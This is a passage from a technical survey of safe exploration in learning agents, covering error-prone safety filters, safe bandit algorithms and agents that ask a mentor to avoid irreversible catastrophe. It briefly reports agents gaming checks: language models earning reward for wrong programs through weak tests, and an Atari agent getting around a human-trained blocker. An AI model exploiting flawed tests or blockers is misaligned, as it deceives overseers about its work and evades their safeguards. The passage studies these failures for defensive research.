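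Keswani and colleagues measured how often their network's predictions failed on actions the agent took. In the three tasks where violations occurred, the network had approved between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Between 3% and 10% of all approved steps preceded a violation in the same episode. The agent's later actions, rather than the approved steps, may have caused some of these violations.

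Another of their experiments seems to contradict the selection effect, in which more candidates give the agent more chances to find the network's errors. When the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, the cost fell from 50% to 31% of the limit for a walking robot and from 40% to zero for a hopping one, and it was zero throughout in three other tasks. A larger set was more likely to include a safe action. The candidates also came from a model trained to stay close to recorded behaviour, so the agent never searched far from familiar actions. But none of these five tasks was among the three in which the researchers had measured the network's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what a wider search does when the filter is known to be poor.

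Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a filter with fixed errors. Small language models learned to write short programs and earned a reward when a program passed its tests. One group trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 extra tests per task. Weak tests accept the same wrong program every time, so these errors don't average out. In the main model, the weak tests added 8.37 points of reward. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests. About 48% were wrong, and the rest had failed because of faults in the tests.

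Training did not make the problem grow, however. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward was already at its usual level in the first steps, and the untrained model had produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points. But these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only 400 steps, and a short test can miss errors that a longer search would find. The Road Runner agent that Saunders and colleagues trained got around the Blocker only after 16 million frames.

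### Reducing the effect

The most direct remedy is to make the filter stricter where it is uncertain. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) proposes training several cost estimators and judging an action by the average of their estimates plus k times the standard deviation. Suppose k is 2 and the limit is 8. Estimates of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 give 7.3, so the action is allowed. Estimates of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 have the same average but give 10.2, so the action is forbidden. This method wrongly forbids more actions, and it fails when all the estimators make the same mistake. For example, if the catalogue lists a slasher film as a comedy, all five may give it a low cost.

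*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a related approach for agents that learn from recordings. During training, it pushes the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen minimum, which discourages the agent from trying actions that the recordings don't cover. Gao and colleagues instead have their agent store the unsafe states it has visited and add an extra cost to similar ones. They report far fewer violations with about the same reward, but the stored states can't help the agent avoid a kind of violation it has never committed.

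A designer can also limit the number of candidate actions the search considers, because beyond some point extra candidates add little reward and a lot of risk. If the candidates' rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of N is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this bound in its analysis of cautious selection. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound by only 22%, from 3.03 to 3.72 standard deviations. If one candidate in a thousand is a false permission, the same increase raises the chance of drawing at least one from about 10% to 63%.

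Some errors can be found before the agent starts to exploit them. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method needs a stricter judge than the filter for at least a sample of cases. For the film account, that means asking the parent about films the recommender would choose, rather than films picked at random. If the parent checks 300 independent choices and finds none forbidden, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That figure holds only while the recommender keeps choosing the same way, so the parent has to check again after the recommender learns more about what the child likes.

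## Bandits that must stay within an unknown limit in every round

Some agents can keep learning about a limit as they act, because each action gives a noisy reading of how close it came to the limit. For example, a hospital program that chooses drug doses might receive a blood test result after each patient is dosed. The difficulty is learning from these readings without exceeding the limit.

Suppose the dose a can be anything from 0 to 1. Its side effect is θa, which must not exceed 0.5, and θ is unknown. After each dose, the agent gets a reading of θa with some random error. Larger doses do more good, so the best dose is the largest one within the limit.

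### A safe place to start

If the agent knows nothing about θ, any dose above zero might be too high. A dose of zero is safe, but its readings contain only random error, so the agent learns nothing about θ and has to give zero forever. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) use a case like this in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* to show that having one safe action may not be enough.

Suppose that earlier trials have shown that θ is at most 1. Every dose up to 0.5 is then safe and belongs to the initial safe set. If the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent needs 62 readings at a dose of 0.5 to estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A very cautious agent that stayed at a dose of 0.1 would learn more slowly, needing 1,537 readings, because the side effect is five times smaller while the error stays the same.

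### Optimistic and pessimistic sets

The agent keeps a version space, which here is the range of θ that fits the readings so far. The optimistic set contains every action that is safe under at least one remaining hypothesis, and the pessimistic set contains only those safe under all of them. Suppose the trials also showed that θ is at least 0.4, and later readings narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.7.

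| Possible values of θ | Pessimistic set ends at | Optimistic set ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 | 1 (the largest dose) |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |

If θ is 0.65, the best safe dose is 0.77. In both rows, the optimistic set contains this dose and the pessimistic set does not, but the largest dose in each set moves towards 0.77 as readings accumulate. An agent that always took the largest dose in the optimistic set would give overdoses while that dose was still above 0.77, whereas an agent that stays in the pessimistic set gives none, provided that the true θ is in the version space.

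### An algorithm that uses both sets

Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm combines two existing kinds of learner. An online learner chooses actions with low loss and ignores safety. A regression oracle predicts the safety readings, and it can be any method with a known limit on its total error. The constraint is f(a, x) ≤ 0, where f is an unknown function from a known hypothesis class. In the dose example, f is θa − 0.5.

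Before the first round, the agent discards every hypothesis that forbids part of the initial safe set in some context. Each round then has six steps:

1. The agent sees the context.
2. It forms the version space from the hypotheses that stay close to the oracle's predictions for past actions. "Close" means that the squared differences add up to no more than the oracle's error limit.
3. It works out the optimistic and pessimistic sets for this context.
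4. The online learner proposes an action from the optimistic set.
5. A map turns the proposal into an action from the pessimistic set.
6. The agent takes this action, and both learners update on the results.

When labels were free of noise, the learner could eliminate a hypothesis after a single contradiction. Here the readings are noisy, so the learner must accumulate evidence against a hypothesis before eliminating it, or one bad reading could rule out the true hypothesis.

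For a linear limit, the map in step 5 shrinks the proposed action towards zero until it reaches the pessimistic set. With θ between 0.6 and 0.7, a proposed dose of 0.83 becomes 0.71. The agent still moves in the most promising direction, as chosen by the optimistic proposal, but only as far as is known to be safe.

Sridharan and Yoo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action the agent takes is safe and its regret stays within a stated bound. The proof allows an opponent to choose the contexts and losses, but it assumes that after each round the agent learns the loss every action would have incurred, which a bandit never does. They also measure regret against a fairly weak policy, the best single action that is safe in every context that comes up. For the family film account, this would be one film that suits both children every evening.

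### What determines the regret

The regret is at most the sum of three terms: the regret of the online learner, a small term that accounts for random draws, and the regret added by falling back to the pessimistic set. The third term is at most a factor κ times the agent's total uncertainty about the safety of the actions it takes.

The exchange rate κ is the reward the agent gives up by retreating to a safer action, divided by how much it can still learn from that action. Retreating from a dose of 0.83 to 0.71 gives up 0.119 in reward. At the lower dose, the side effects predicted by the remaining values of θ differ by up to 0.071, so κ is about 1.7. If κ has a fixed upper limit, the agent gives up a lot of reward in a retreat only when it still has a lot to learn from the safer action. As it learns, it gives up less reward by retreating.

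The eluder dimension of the hypothesis class limits the total uncertainty. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is new at scale ε. An action is new at scale ε if two hypotheses in the class differ by more than ε on it but nearly agree on all the earlier actions, with squared differences that add up to at most ε².

With N hypotheses, it is at most N − 1, the same as Li and colleagues' limit on the number of "don't know" answers. For linear functions of d features, it grows in proportion to d ln(1/ε). But in the earlier example, where the parent forbids at most one film in a catalogue of 27,000, it is 27,000.

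A small eluder dimension does not guarantee that the agent can safely find the best action. Suppose a treatment mixes two drugs, and the initial safe set contains only doses of the first. The agent can measure the first drug's side effects perfectly and still learn nothing about the second's. If the best treatment includes the second drug, the agent can never safely discover it.

Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this result. If no map can keep the added loss from retreating in proportion to what the agent learns, there is a safe set that the agent can't expand even with perfect readings of everything in it. Every action in this set is worse than the best safe action by at least a fixed amount c, so any algorithm guaranteed to be safe has a regret of at least cT over T rounds. The theorem covers problems with no context and a fixed loss, and applies only as the number of rounds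 grows without limit.

The difficulty comes from requiring safety in every round. If only the total violation must grow more slowly than T, the agent can skip the map and take the online learner's choice from the optimistic set. Its regret is then only the online learner's regret, and the uncertainty term limits its total violation instead.

For linear losses and limits, the regret bound is proportional to (d/b)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where b is the radius of the initial safe set. Sridharan and Yoo say that the best earlier rate for this problem was T^(2/3).

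They also treat a finite list of actions, assuming that any two hypotheses differ by some minimum amount on at least one initially safe action. The agent repeatedly takes the action on which the remaining hypotheses differ most, until only one hypothesis is left. The rule as printed searches the whole list for this action, so it could select a forbidden one. To be safe, it has to search only the pessimistic set.

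### Yes-or-no labels

The same algorithm can use binary labels if the chance of an "unsafe" label rises smoothly with f. The regression oracle is then a form of logistic regression. On the usual logistic curve, an action at the limit gets an "unsafe" label 50% of the time, and one 0.1 inside the limit 47.5% of the time. By Li and colleagues' formula for a biased coin, the agent needs about 3,000 labels to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence.

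If the teacher is consistent, an agent that acts only within the pessimistic set never expands it. For example, a parent might always say "safe" for a permitted film and "unsafe" for a forbidden one. Every remaining hypothesis already predicts "safe" for the films in the pessimistic set, so the parent's answers about those films rule out no hypotheses.

An agent that may never make a mistake therefore needs feedback that shows how close it came to making one. A parent can give this feedback by saying "that was fine, but it's about as scary as I'd go." A hesitant parent also gives it, because their answers become less consistent near the boundary. A plain yes or no from a parent with firm views doesn't show how close the agent came, so the agent can widen its boundary only by risking a violation or asking about a film before showing it.

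### Safe linear bandits

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a bandit in which each action is a list of numbers and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them. The same unknown weights determine the limit, and the agent observes only the loss, with noise. The paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, takes random actions from a small initial safe set for the first T′ rounds. In each later round, it chooses the action in the pessimistic set whose loss could plausibly be the lowest.

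Its regret depends on where the best safe action lies. If that action is inside the limit by a known margin, the regret grows as √T, because the pessimistic set can grow to include the action, which can then be chosen. If the best action is exactly at the limit, as in the dose example, the regret grows as T^(2/3).

A rough calculation explains this second rate. The random rounds add regret proportional to T′, and the error they leave adds about 1/√T′ in each later round, or T/√T′ in total. The two amounts are roughly equal when T′ is about T^(2/3).

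Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give the limit its own unknown weights and let the agent see a noisy reading of the cost. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, uses random draws only for the reward. Among the actions x that satisfy

x·μ̂ + β √( xᵀV⁻¹x ) ≤ C,

it takes the one with the highest drawn reward. Here μ̂ is the estimate of the cost weights, C is the limit, and the second term is the same kind of margin of error as in action elimination. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling also drew its permission scores at random, so a forbidden film could get through on a lucky draw. Safe-LTS avoids this by always assuming the highest plausible cost.

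Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of Safe-LTS grows as d^(3/2)√T, the same rate as Thompson sampling without the safety limit. But the proof requires the random draws to be larger by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where L and S are upper bounds on the size of the actions and the weights. If both are 1 and C is 0.5, the draws must be five times as large. The larger draws are needed because the best action may lie outside the pessimistic set, so a safe action has to look much better than it is before the agent explores in the right direction.

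### The price of small slack

Many of these methods start from one known safe action. Its slack, the margin by which it stays inside the limit, determines how far the agent can safely move away from it. Suppose the agent wants to take an action that might exceed the limit by up to M. It can take a mixture with a share ρ of this action and 1 − ρ of the safe one. The mixture stays within the limit as long as

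ρ ≤ slack / (slack + M).

With M = 0.1, a slack of 0.5 allows a share of 83%, a slack of 0.1 allows 50%, and a slack of 0.01 allows 9%. When the slack is small, the agent gives up most of the reward it was aiming for and learns little about the action it wanted to try.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) makes up for this with extra optimism about reward. If τ is the limit and c₀ the cost of the safe action, its algorithm multiplies the margin of error for the reward by

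(2 + τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀).

This factor is 5 for a slack of 0.5, 21 for a slack of 0.1 and 201 for a slack of 0.01. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) also combine known safe actions with exploratory ones to expand the safe set, and prove that the expected regret is at most of order √T log T. In their problem, an action is safe if its expected reward is above a threshold.

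A mixture of two doses is a dose in between, but the recommender can only mix 83% slasher with 17% cartoon by choosing between the two films at random with those probabilities. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* and *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) both limit the expected cost of such a random choice. If a forbidden film has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the recommender can show a forbidden film with a 10% chance every evening and still meet the limit in every round. Sridharan and Yoo note that *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) replaces the limit in expectation with one that holds with high probability.

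### Random draws for the limit as well

In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) took a less cautious approach to choosing the quality at which Facebook uploads users' videos. Higher quality makes a larger file, which takes longer to upload and fails more often. The agent should raise quality without reducing the reliability of any upload by more than a fraction α, compared with the existing system's choice.

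In each round, their algorithm draws one model of quality and reliability from its current beliefs, keeps the actions that meet the constraint under that model, and takes the one with the highest quality under it. This filter is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. If an action breaks the constraint and the agent's estimate places it one standard deviation on the violating side of the limit, it still passes the filter in about 16% of rounds.

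Daulton and colleagues compared the Thompson sampling algorithm with two versions of an algorithm that uses confidence bounds, on 1,000 artificial problems with 100 actions each. One version applied the constraint to the running total and eventually broke it in more than 40% of individual rounds when α was large. The other applied the constraint to each round and never broke it, but it usually stayed close to the existing system's action and had much higher regret. Thompson sampling had low regret and eventually learned a policy that met the constraint in most rounds, though its random draws still caused occasional violations. Daulton and colleagues suggest using a smaller α to reduce violations, but they leave any proof about violations to future work.

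They apply the constraint to each upload for fairness. A limit on overall reliability would let the platform make uploads less reliable for people with high-quality videos, as long as it made other uploads more reliable to compensate.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, also draw both the reward and the limits at random, but their main algorithm, S-COLTS, corrects the result before acting. It starts with a known safe action and takes it repeatedly until it knows the slack to within a factor of two, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/slack². After that, it returns to the safe action whenever it is still too unsure of that action's cost. In all other rounds, it takes three steps:

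1. It draws weights for the reward and for each limit.
2. It finds the best action according to these weights.
3. It mixes this action with the safe one, using the largest share for which the estimated cost plus the margin of error stays within every limit.

The third step keeps the agent safe whatever weights it drew, so an unlucky draw can cost only reward.

This kind of exploration is harder when there are several limits. To make progress, the agent needs random draws that make the best safe action look both rewarding and permitted. If each of nine limits had its own independent draw, with an even chance of making that action look safer, all nine would do so in only one round out of 512 on average. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore add one random vector to the reward weights and subtract the same vector from the weights of every limit. A draw that makes the best action look better then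 also makes it look safer under every limit.

With high probability, S-COLTS commits no violations. Apart from logarithms, its regret is at most proportional to

(1 + Δ/Γ) √(d³T) + d²Δ/Γ²,

where Γ is the slack of the safe action and Δ is how much less reward it earns than the best safe action. If Δ is 0.4, the first factor is 1.8 for a slack of 0.5 and 9 for a slack of 0.05. Safe-LTS has the same kind of bound, and Gangrade and Saligrama report that earlier work had shown the 1/Γ² term to be unavoidable.

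S-COLTS improves on Safe-LTS mainly in computing time. Safe-LTS must find the best action under curved limits, because the margin of error is a curved function of the action. S-COLTS searches under straight limits and uses the curved ones only to find the share in the last step. In 100 runs of 50,000 rounds, with nine features and nine limits, S-COLTS took 18.7 minutes in total and Safe-LTS took 96.7, about 5.2 times as long. S-COLTS also had slightly lower regret. Neither algorithm violated a limit, although the settings allowed a 10% chance of failure in each run. But zero was a known safe action in this test, so S-COLTS didn't have to estimate the slack first. The random draws were also about ten times smaller than the regret proof requires, though this doesn't affect the guarantee against violations.

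Two further versions work without a known safe action, at the price of some violations.

| Version | What it requires | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | A known safe action with some slack | None | Grows as √T, multiplied by 1 + Δ/Γ |
| E-COLTS | Some action with slack, which the agent need not know | Grows as √T | Grows as √T, with the factor for the most favourable such action |
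| R-COLTS | At least one permitted action | Grows as √T | Grows as √T, whatever the slack |

"Total violation" adds up the amount by which each action exceeds a limit, so cautious rounds can't offset bad ones. E-COLTS sets some rounds aside for exploration, while R-COLTS makes several draws per round and uses the most promising. Even a total that grows slowly can be large in practice. When Gangrade and Saligrama ran the simplest version, with one draw per round and no rounds set aside for exploration, they reported a total of about 3,300 over 50,000 rounds, an average of 0.066 per round, or about a quarter of the limit of 0.27.

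### SafeOpt and the regions it can't reach

Many limits aren't linear. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), the agent assumes only that similar actions have similar values. An action is safe if its value is above a threshold. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, turns past readings into an estimate and a standard deviation for every action. The standard deviation is small near actions the agent has tried and large far from them. The estimate plus or minus a few standard deviations gives a plausible range for each action's value.

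Their algorithm, SafeOpt, also uses a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the value at a = 0.3 is almost certainly at least 0.8, and the slope is never more than 2. The value can't fall from 0.8 to 0.5 over a distance of less than 0.15, so every action from 0.3 to 0.45 is safe. If the agent then tries 0.45 and finds that its value is at least 0.7, the safe set extends to 0.55. In each round, SafeOpt considers the actions that might have the highest value and those that might expand the safe set, and tries the one with the widest range of plausible values.

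Suppose actions from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.7 to 1 are safe, those in between are not, and the best action is at 0.9. If SafeOpt starts at 0.3, it never reaches 0.9. Any reading from the first safe region that proved 0.7 safe would also prove the actions between 0.55 and 0.7 safe, and they are not. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt approaches the best action it can reach safely. SafeOpt can reach the second region only if its initial safe set includes an action there.

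Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendation and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. For films, a threshold on value is a poor substitute for a parent's standard, because if value means the child's rating, a slasher film that the child would love counts as safe. The method suits machines better, because their performance often shows directly how close they are to failure. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used it in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* to tune the controllers of small four-rotor drones. Engineers can usually get a first controller from a model of such a machine, and that controller can serve as the initial safe set.

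*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) uses a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe. It proves an upper bound on the probability of failure but does not rule failure out.

### Episodes with changing states

These methods treat each round separately. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends optimistic and pessimistic estimates to episodes in which actions change the state, and the limit applies to the total over an episode. Its example is a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time but must not run out of battery.

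Kitamura and colleagues' agent starts with a safe policy that has some slack, and follows it when still unsure how safe it is. In the bandit version, this means when the margin of error for the policy's safety is more than half its slack. Otherwise, the agent chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that meet the limit under a pessimistic estimate. For the bandit version, they prove that the number of rounds spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Using the safe policy in a fixed share of rounds would make regret grow in proportion to that total.

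For problems with a linear structure, the full algorithm's regret over K episodes grows as √K. The regret bound is also proportional to 1/slack and to the fourth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. With high probability there are no violations, meaning that every policy the agent uses keeps the expected total within the limit, but a single unlucky flight could still drain the battery.

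### When the assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. In the dose example, suppose the side effect is 0.65a up to a dose of 0.5 and then rises by 2 for each extra unit of dose. Readings at 0.5 are consistent with a straight line with θ = 0.65, and after 62 of them the agent is confident that θ lies between about 0.6 and 0.7. It therefore treats a dose of 0.71 as safe, but the side effect at that dose is about 0.75, which is about 50% above the limit. Further readings could show that no straight line fits, but only after a patient has received the overdose.

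Safe-LUCB's initial safe set also depends on an assumed upper limit on the size of the unknown weights. If the agent assumes θ is at most 1 but it is actually 1.2, the first dose of 0.5 has a side effect of 0.6. The width of the intervals also depends on an assumption, the size of the errors in the readings. If the real errors are twice as large as assumed, a 95% interval contains the true value only 67% of the time.

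SafeOpt has a similar weakness because it relies on an assumed maximum slope. If the slope can be as steep as 4 instead of 2, the value at a = 0.45 in the earlier example could be as low as 0.2, far below the threshold of 0.5. Assuming a maximum slope of 10 would be safer, but would cut the first step from 0.15 to 0.03. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises this kind of extra setting and points out that most earlier methods have to divide a continuous range of actions into a grid. Its alternative chooses the most informative safe action directly from the Gaussian process, which still includes an assumption about how smooth the function is.

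A new context is less dangerous if the agent can tell from the features that it is new. Suppose an agent has treated 10,000 adults and no children, and it uses separate weights for the effects on adults and children. Its margin of error for a child is as wide as on the first day, so it returns to the initial safe set. If age isn't among the features, the agent gives the child an adult dose with full confidence. The regret bound in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* also assumes that contexts come independently from one fixed distribution, which fails once a hospital for adults starts admitting children.

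Returning to the initial safe set helps only if that set is safe for the new patient. Sridharan and Yoo assume that it is safe in every context. Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to expect one action to be safe with a large margin in every context. They suggest it would be more natural to start from a policy that gives a safe action for each context, such as a standard dose for each age and weight. But the slack of that action would vary between patients, and the agent may be unable to estimate it for a kind of patient it hasn't seen. Without that estimate, it can't determine how far it can safely move from the standard dose. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open.

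## Asking the teacher when mistakes cannot be undone

If an agent knows no safe action to fall back on and can't measure how close it came to a limit, it can still ask the teacher what to do. Several researchers have worked out how often it must ask to avoid an irreversible error, such as a fatal dose or a wrecked machine.

### Why low average regret is not enough

Low average regret still allows many mistakes in total. In bandit problems, regret commonly grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so an agent might make 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds. If each mistake has a 1% chance of killing a patient, the chance that nobody dies is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

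In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes a machine with two levers. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent pulls it, and the other breaks the machine, which then never gives a reward again. If the agent doesn't know which lever is which, any rule it follows loses an amount of reward proportional to T in at least one of the two cases. Kosoy calls a state like the broken machine a trap.

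Many guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that traps don't exist or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Others are defined by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has broken the machine scores perfectly from then on, because no action could earn more reward. Kosoy points out that sufficiently general algorithms built for such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter.

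### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of rewards with a product. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. In round t, the agent sees an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the sum is 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the product is about 0.37.

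The agent never observes these payoffs. A hospital finds out whether a patient died, but not how likely the death was. The agent's only source of information is the teacher, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor. When the agent asks, the teacher reveals the action they would take for the current input, and the agent takes it. If π(x) is the teacher's action for input x, the agent's regret is

R = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

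If the teacher would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to ask the teacher in a share of rounds that approaches zero.

A longer run can carry less total risk because the agent knows the number of rounds, T, in advance and chooses its settings accordingly. An agent that faces a million rounds is more careful from the first round than one that faces a thousand.

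### Local generalisation

The agent needs some reason to think that an answer about one input applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

| μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the current input, x′ is another input, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, and L is a constant. The left side is the change in safety if the agent takes the teacher's action for x′ instead of the teacher's action for x. Suppose the input is a blood test result between 0 and 1, L is 1, and a doctor gives a drug to a patient whose result is 0.40. Giving the drug to a patient whose result is 0.41 is at most one percentage point less safe than whatever the doctor would have done for that patient.

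The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far an input is from earlier ones. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the features describe the situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead jumps above 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure of distance, and better features would place the two spots far apart.

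Local generalisation rules out cases where the right action changes at a sharp boundary and the wrong action is certain to be disastrous. Suppose the doctor gives the drug only when the test result falls in some unknown interval, and any other choice is fatal. Two patients on either side of the interval's edge can have almost identical results, yet treating one like the other would be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that in this setting, an agent that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if patients arrive at random.

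To see why, suppose the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds, and the interval is picked at random from about 31,600 equal sections of the range of results. The agent has at most a 3.2% chance of finding the interval with its questions. About 32 patients will have results in the interval, so if the agent misses it and never gives the drug, it will fail on the first of them. If it gives the drug in some other section, it will fail there instead. A yes-or-no permission therefore fits the theory only if actions just over the boundary do almost no harm.

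### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalisation, the agent can't succeed if there is no limit on how irregular the teacher's policy can be. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from the teacher's answer in another.

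Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million rounds. The agent can ask about at most 1% of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it is wrong in about 495,000 rounds. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the teacher's 100% to about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

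The proof depends on choosing a suitable number of sections. With a million sections, one per round, the dips would be so shallow that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. With 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. Whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, some number of sections in between makes the worst-case regret approach 1, even if the agent knows L and every future input in advance.

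### Restricting the teacher's policy

The proof works only if the teacher's choice can switch any number of times across the range. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that is simple by one of two measures.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs that permit every score below them, because no cut-off permits a high score and forbids a lower one. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best learner, if the learner hears the right answer after every round. It is infinite for cut-offs between 0 and 1, because the opponent can keep choosing a score in the middle of the range that earlier answers leave undetermined.

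If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs. If only the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee also requires that no small range of inputs is too likely.

### An algorithm that votes and checks distances

The agent first replaces the class with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates it, and gives every candidate the same weight. It then chooses a small number ε and repeats these steps in each round:

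1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it asks the teacher and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. If it hasn't asked, it draws a candidate at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this candidate proposes.
3. It looks for the nearest stored input for which the teacher chose the proposed action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), where n is the number of features, it asks the teacher, takes the teacher's action and stores the answer.
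4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The third step checks whether a nearby answer supports the particular action. Suppose the doctor withheld the drug at 0.50 and gave it at 0.60, and the agent asks when the nearest supporting answer is more than 0.05 away. For a patient at 0.51, the agent can withhold the drug without asking, because the nearest supporting answer is 0.01 away. If the candidate proposes giving the drug, the nearest supporting answer is 0.09 away, so the agent asks.

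The weighted vote limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. The number of mistakes is roughly proportional to Tε, and each adds a risk of at most Lε^(1/n). A smaller ε therefore reduces the total risk but requires more questions. The agent asks √(T/ε) random questions and can need about 1/ε more to cover the range of inputs.

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The table shows the result for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

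| | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random question in each round | 10% | 72% |
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Growth of questions | T^(5/6), about 100,000 | T^(41/42), about 720,000 |
| Growth of regret | T^(−1/3), about 0.01 | T^(−1/21), about 0.52 |

With ten features, the agent asks in most rounds and still has almost no guarantee. The share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero, but would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. The regret bound also includes the omitted factors log(1/ε) × log T, whose product is about 127 for one feature and a million rounds. This raises the bound from 0.01 to 1.27. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until T is much larger.

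The agent's chance of asking a random question stays the same throughout a run, although Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as becoming self-sufficient over time. An agent with one feature and a million rounds still asks in at least 10% of rounds at the end. The chance is lower only if the agent is set up for a longer run.

The paper also gives an algorithm for a single feature, with explicit constants in its bound. The algorithm divides the feature's range into buckets of length 1/g, asks the teacher once in each bucket, and reuses the answer there. After T/g rounds in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks once in each half. If the teacher's action is constant on each of K segments of a range from 0 to 1, the agent asks at most 5g questions and its regret is at most 2LKT/g², even if an opponent chooses the inputs. For example, with a single cut-off (K = 2), L = 1, T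 = 1,000,000 and g = 20,000, the agent asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

If inputs are random, an agent that knows which side of the cut-off is permitted could avoid all mistakes by asking whenever an input is undetermined. The probability of this in round t is at most 2/t, so the agent would ask fewer than 30 questions on average in a million rounds. But an opponent choosing the inputs could force a question in every round. The bucket algorithm avoids this by accepting small errors near the cut-off.

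### When an action changes what comes next

The catastrophe model evaluates the teacher and the agent on the same inputs, which hides some of the harm an action can do. If the agent breaks the machine, the teacher is also scored on rounds with a broken machine. Plaut and colleagues remove this limitation in their 2025 paper. The teacher and the agent start in the same state, but each then continues from the results of its own actions. Regret is the difference in their expected total reward, so if the teacher pulls the good lever and the agent pulls the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly T. The environment can have infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent.

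Local generalisation now applies to the next state. If the agent uses the teacher's action from a state at distance r, the probability that the next state falls in any given set changes by at most Lr.

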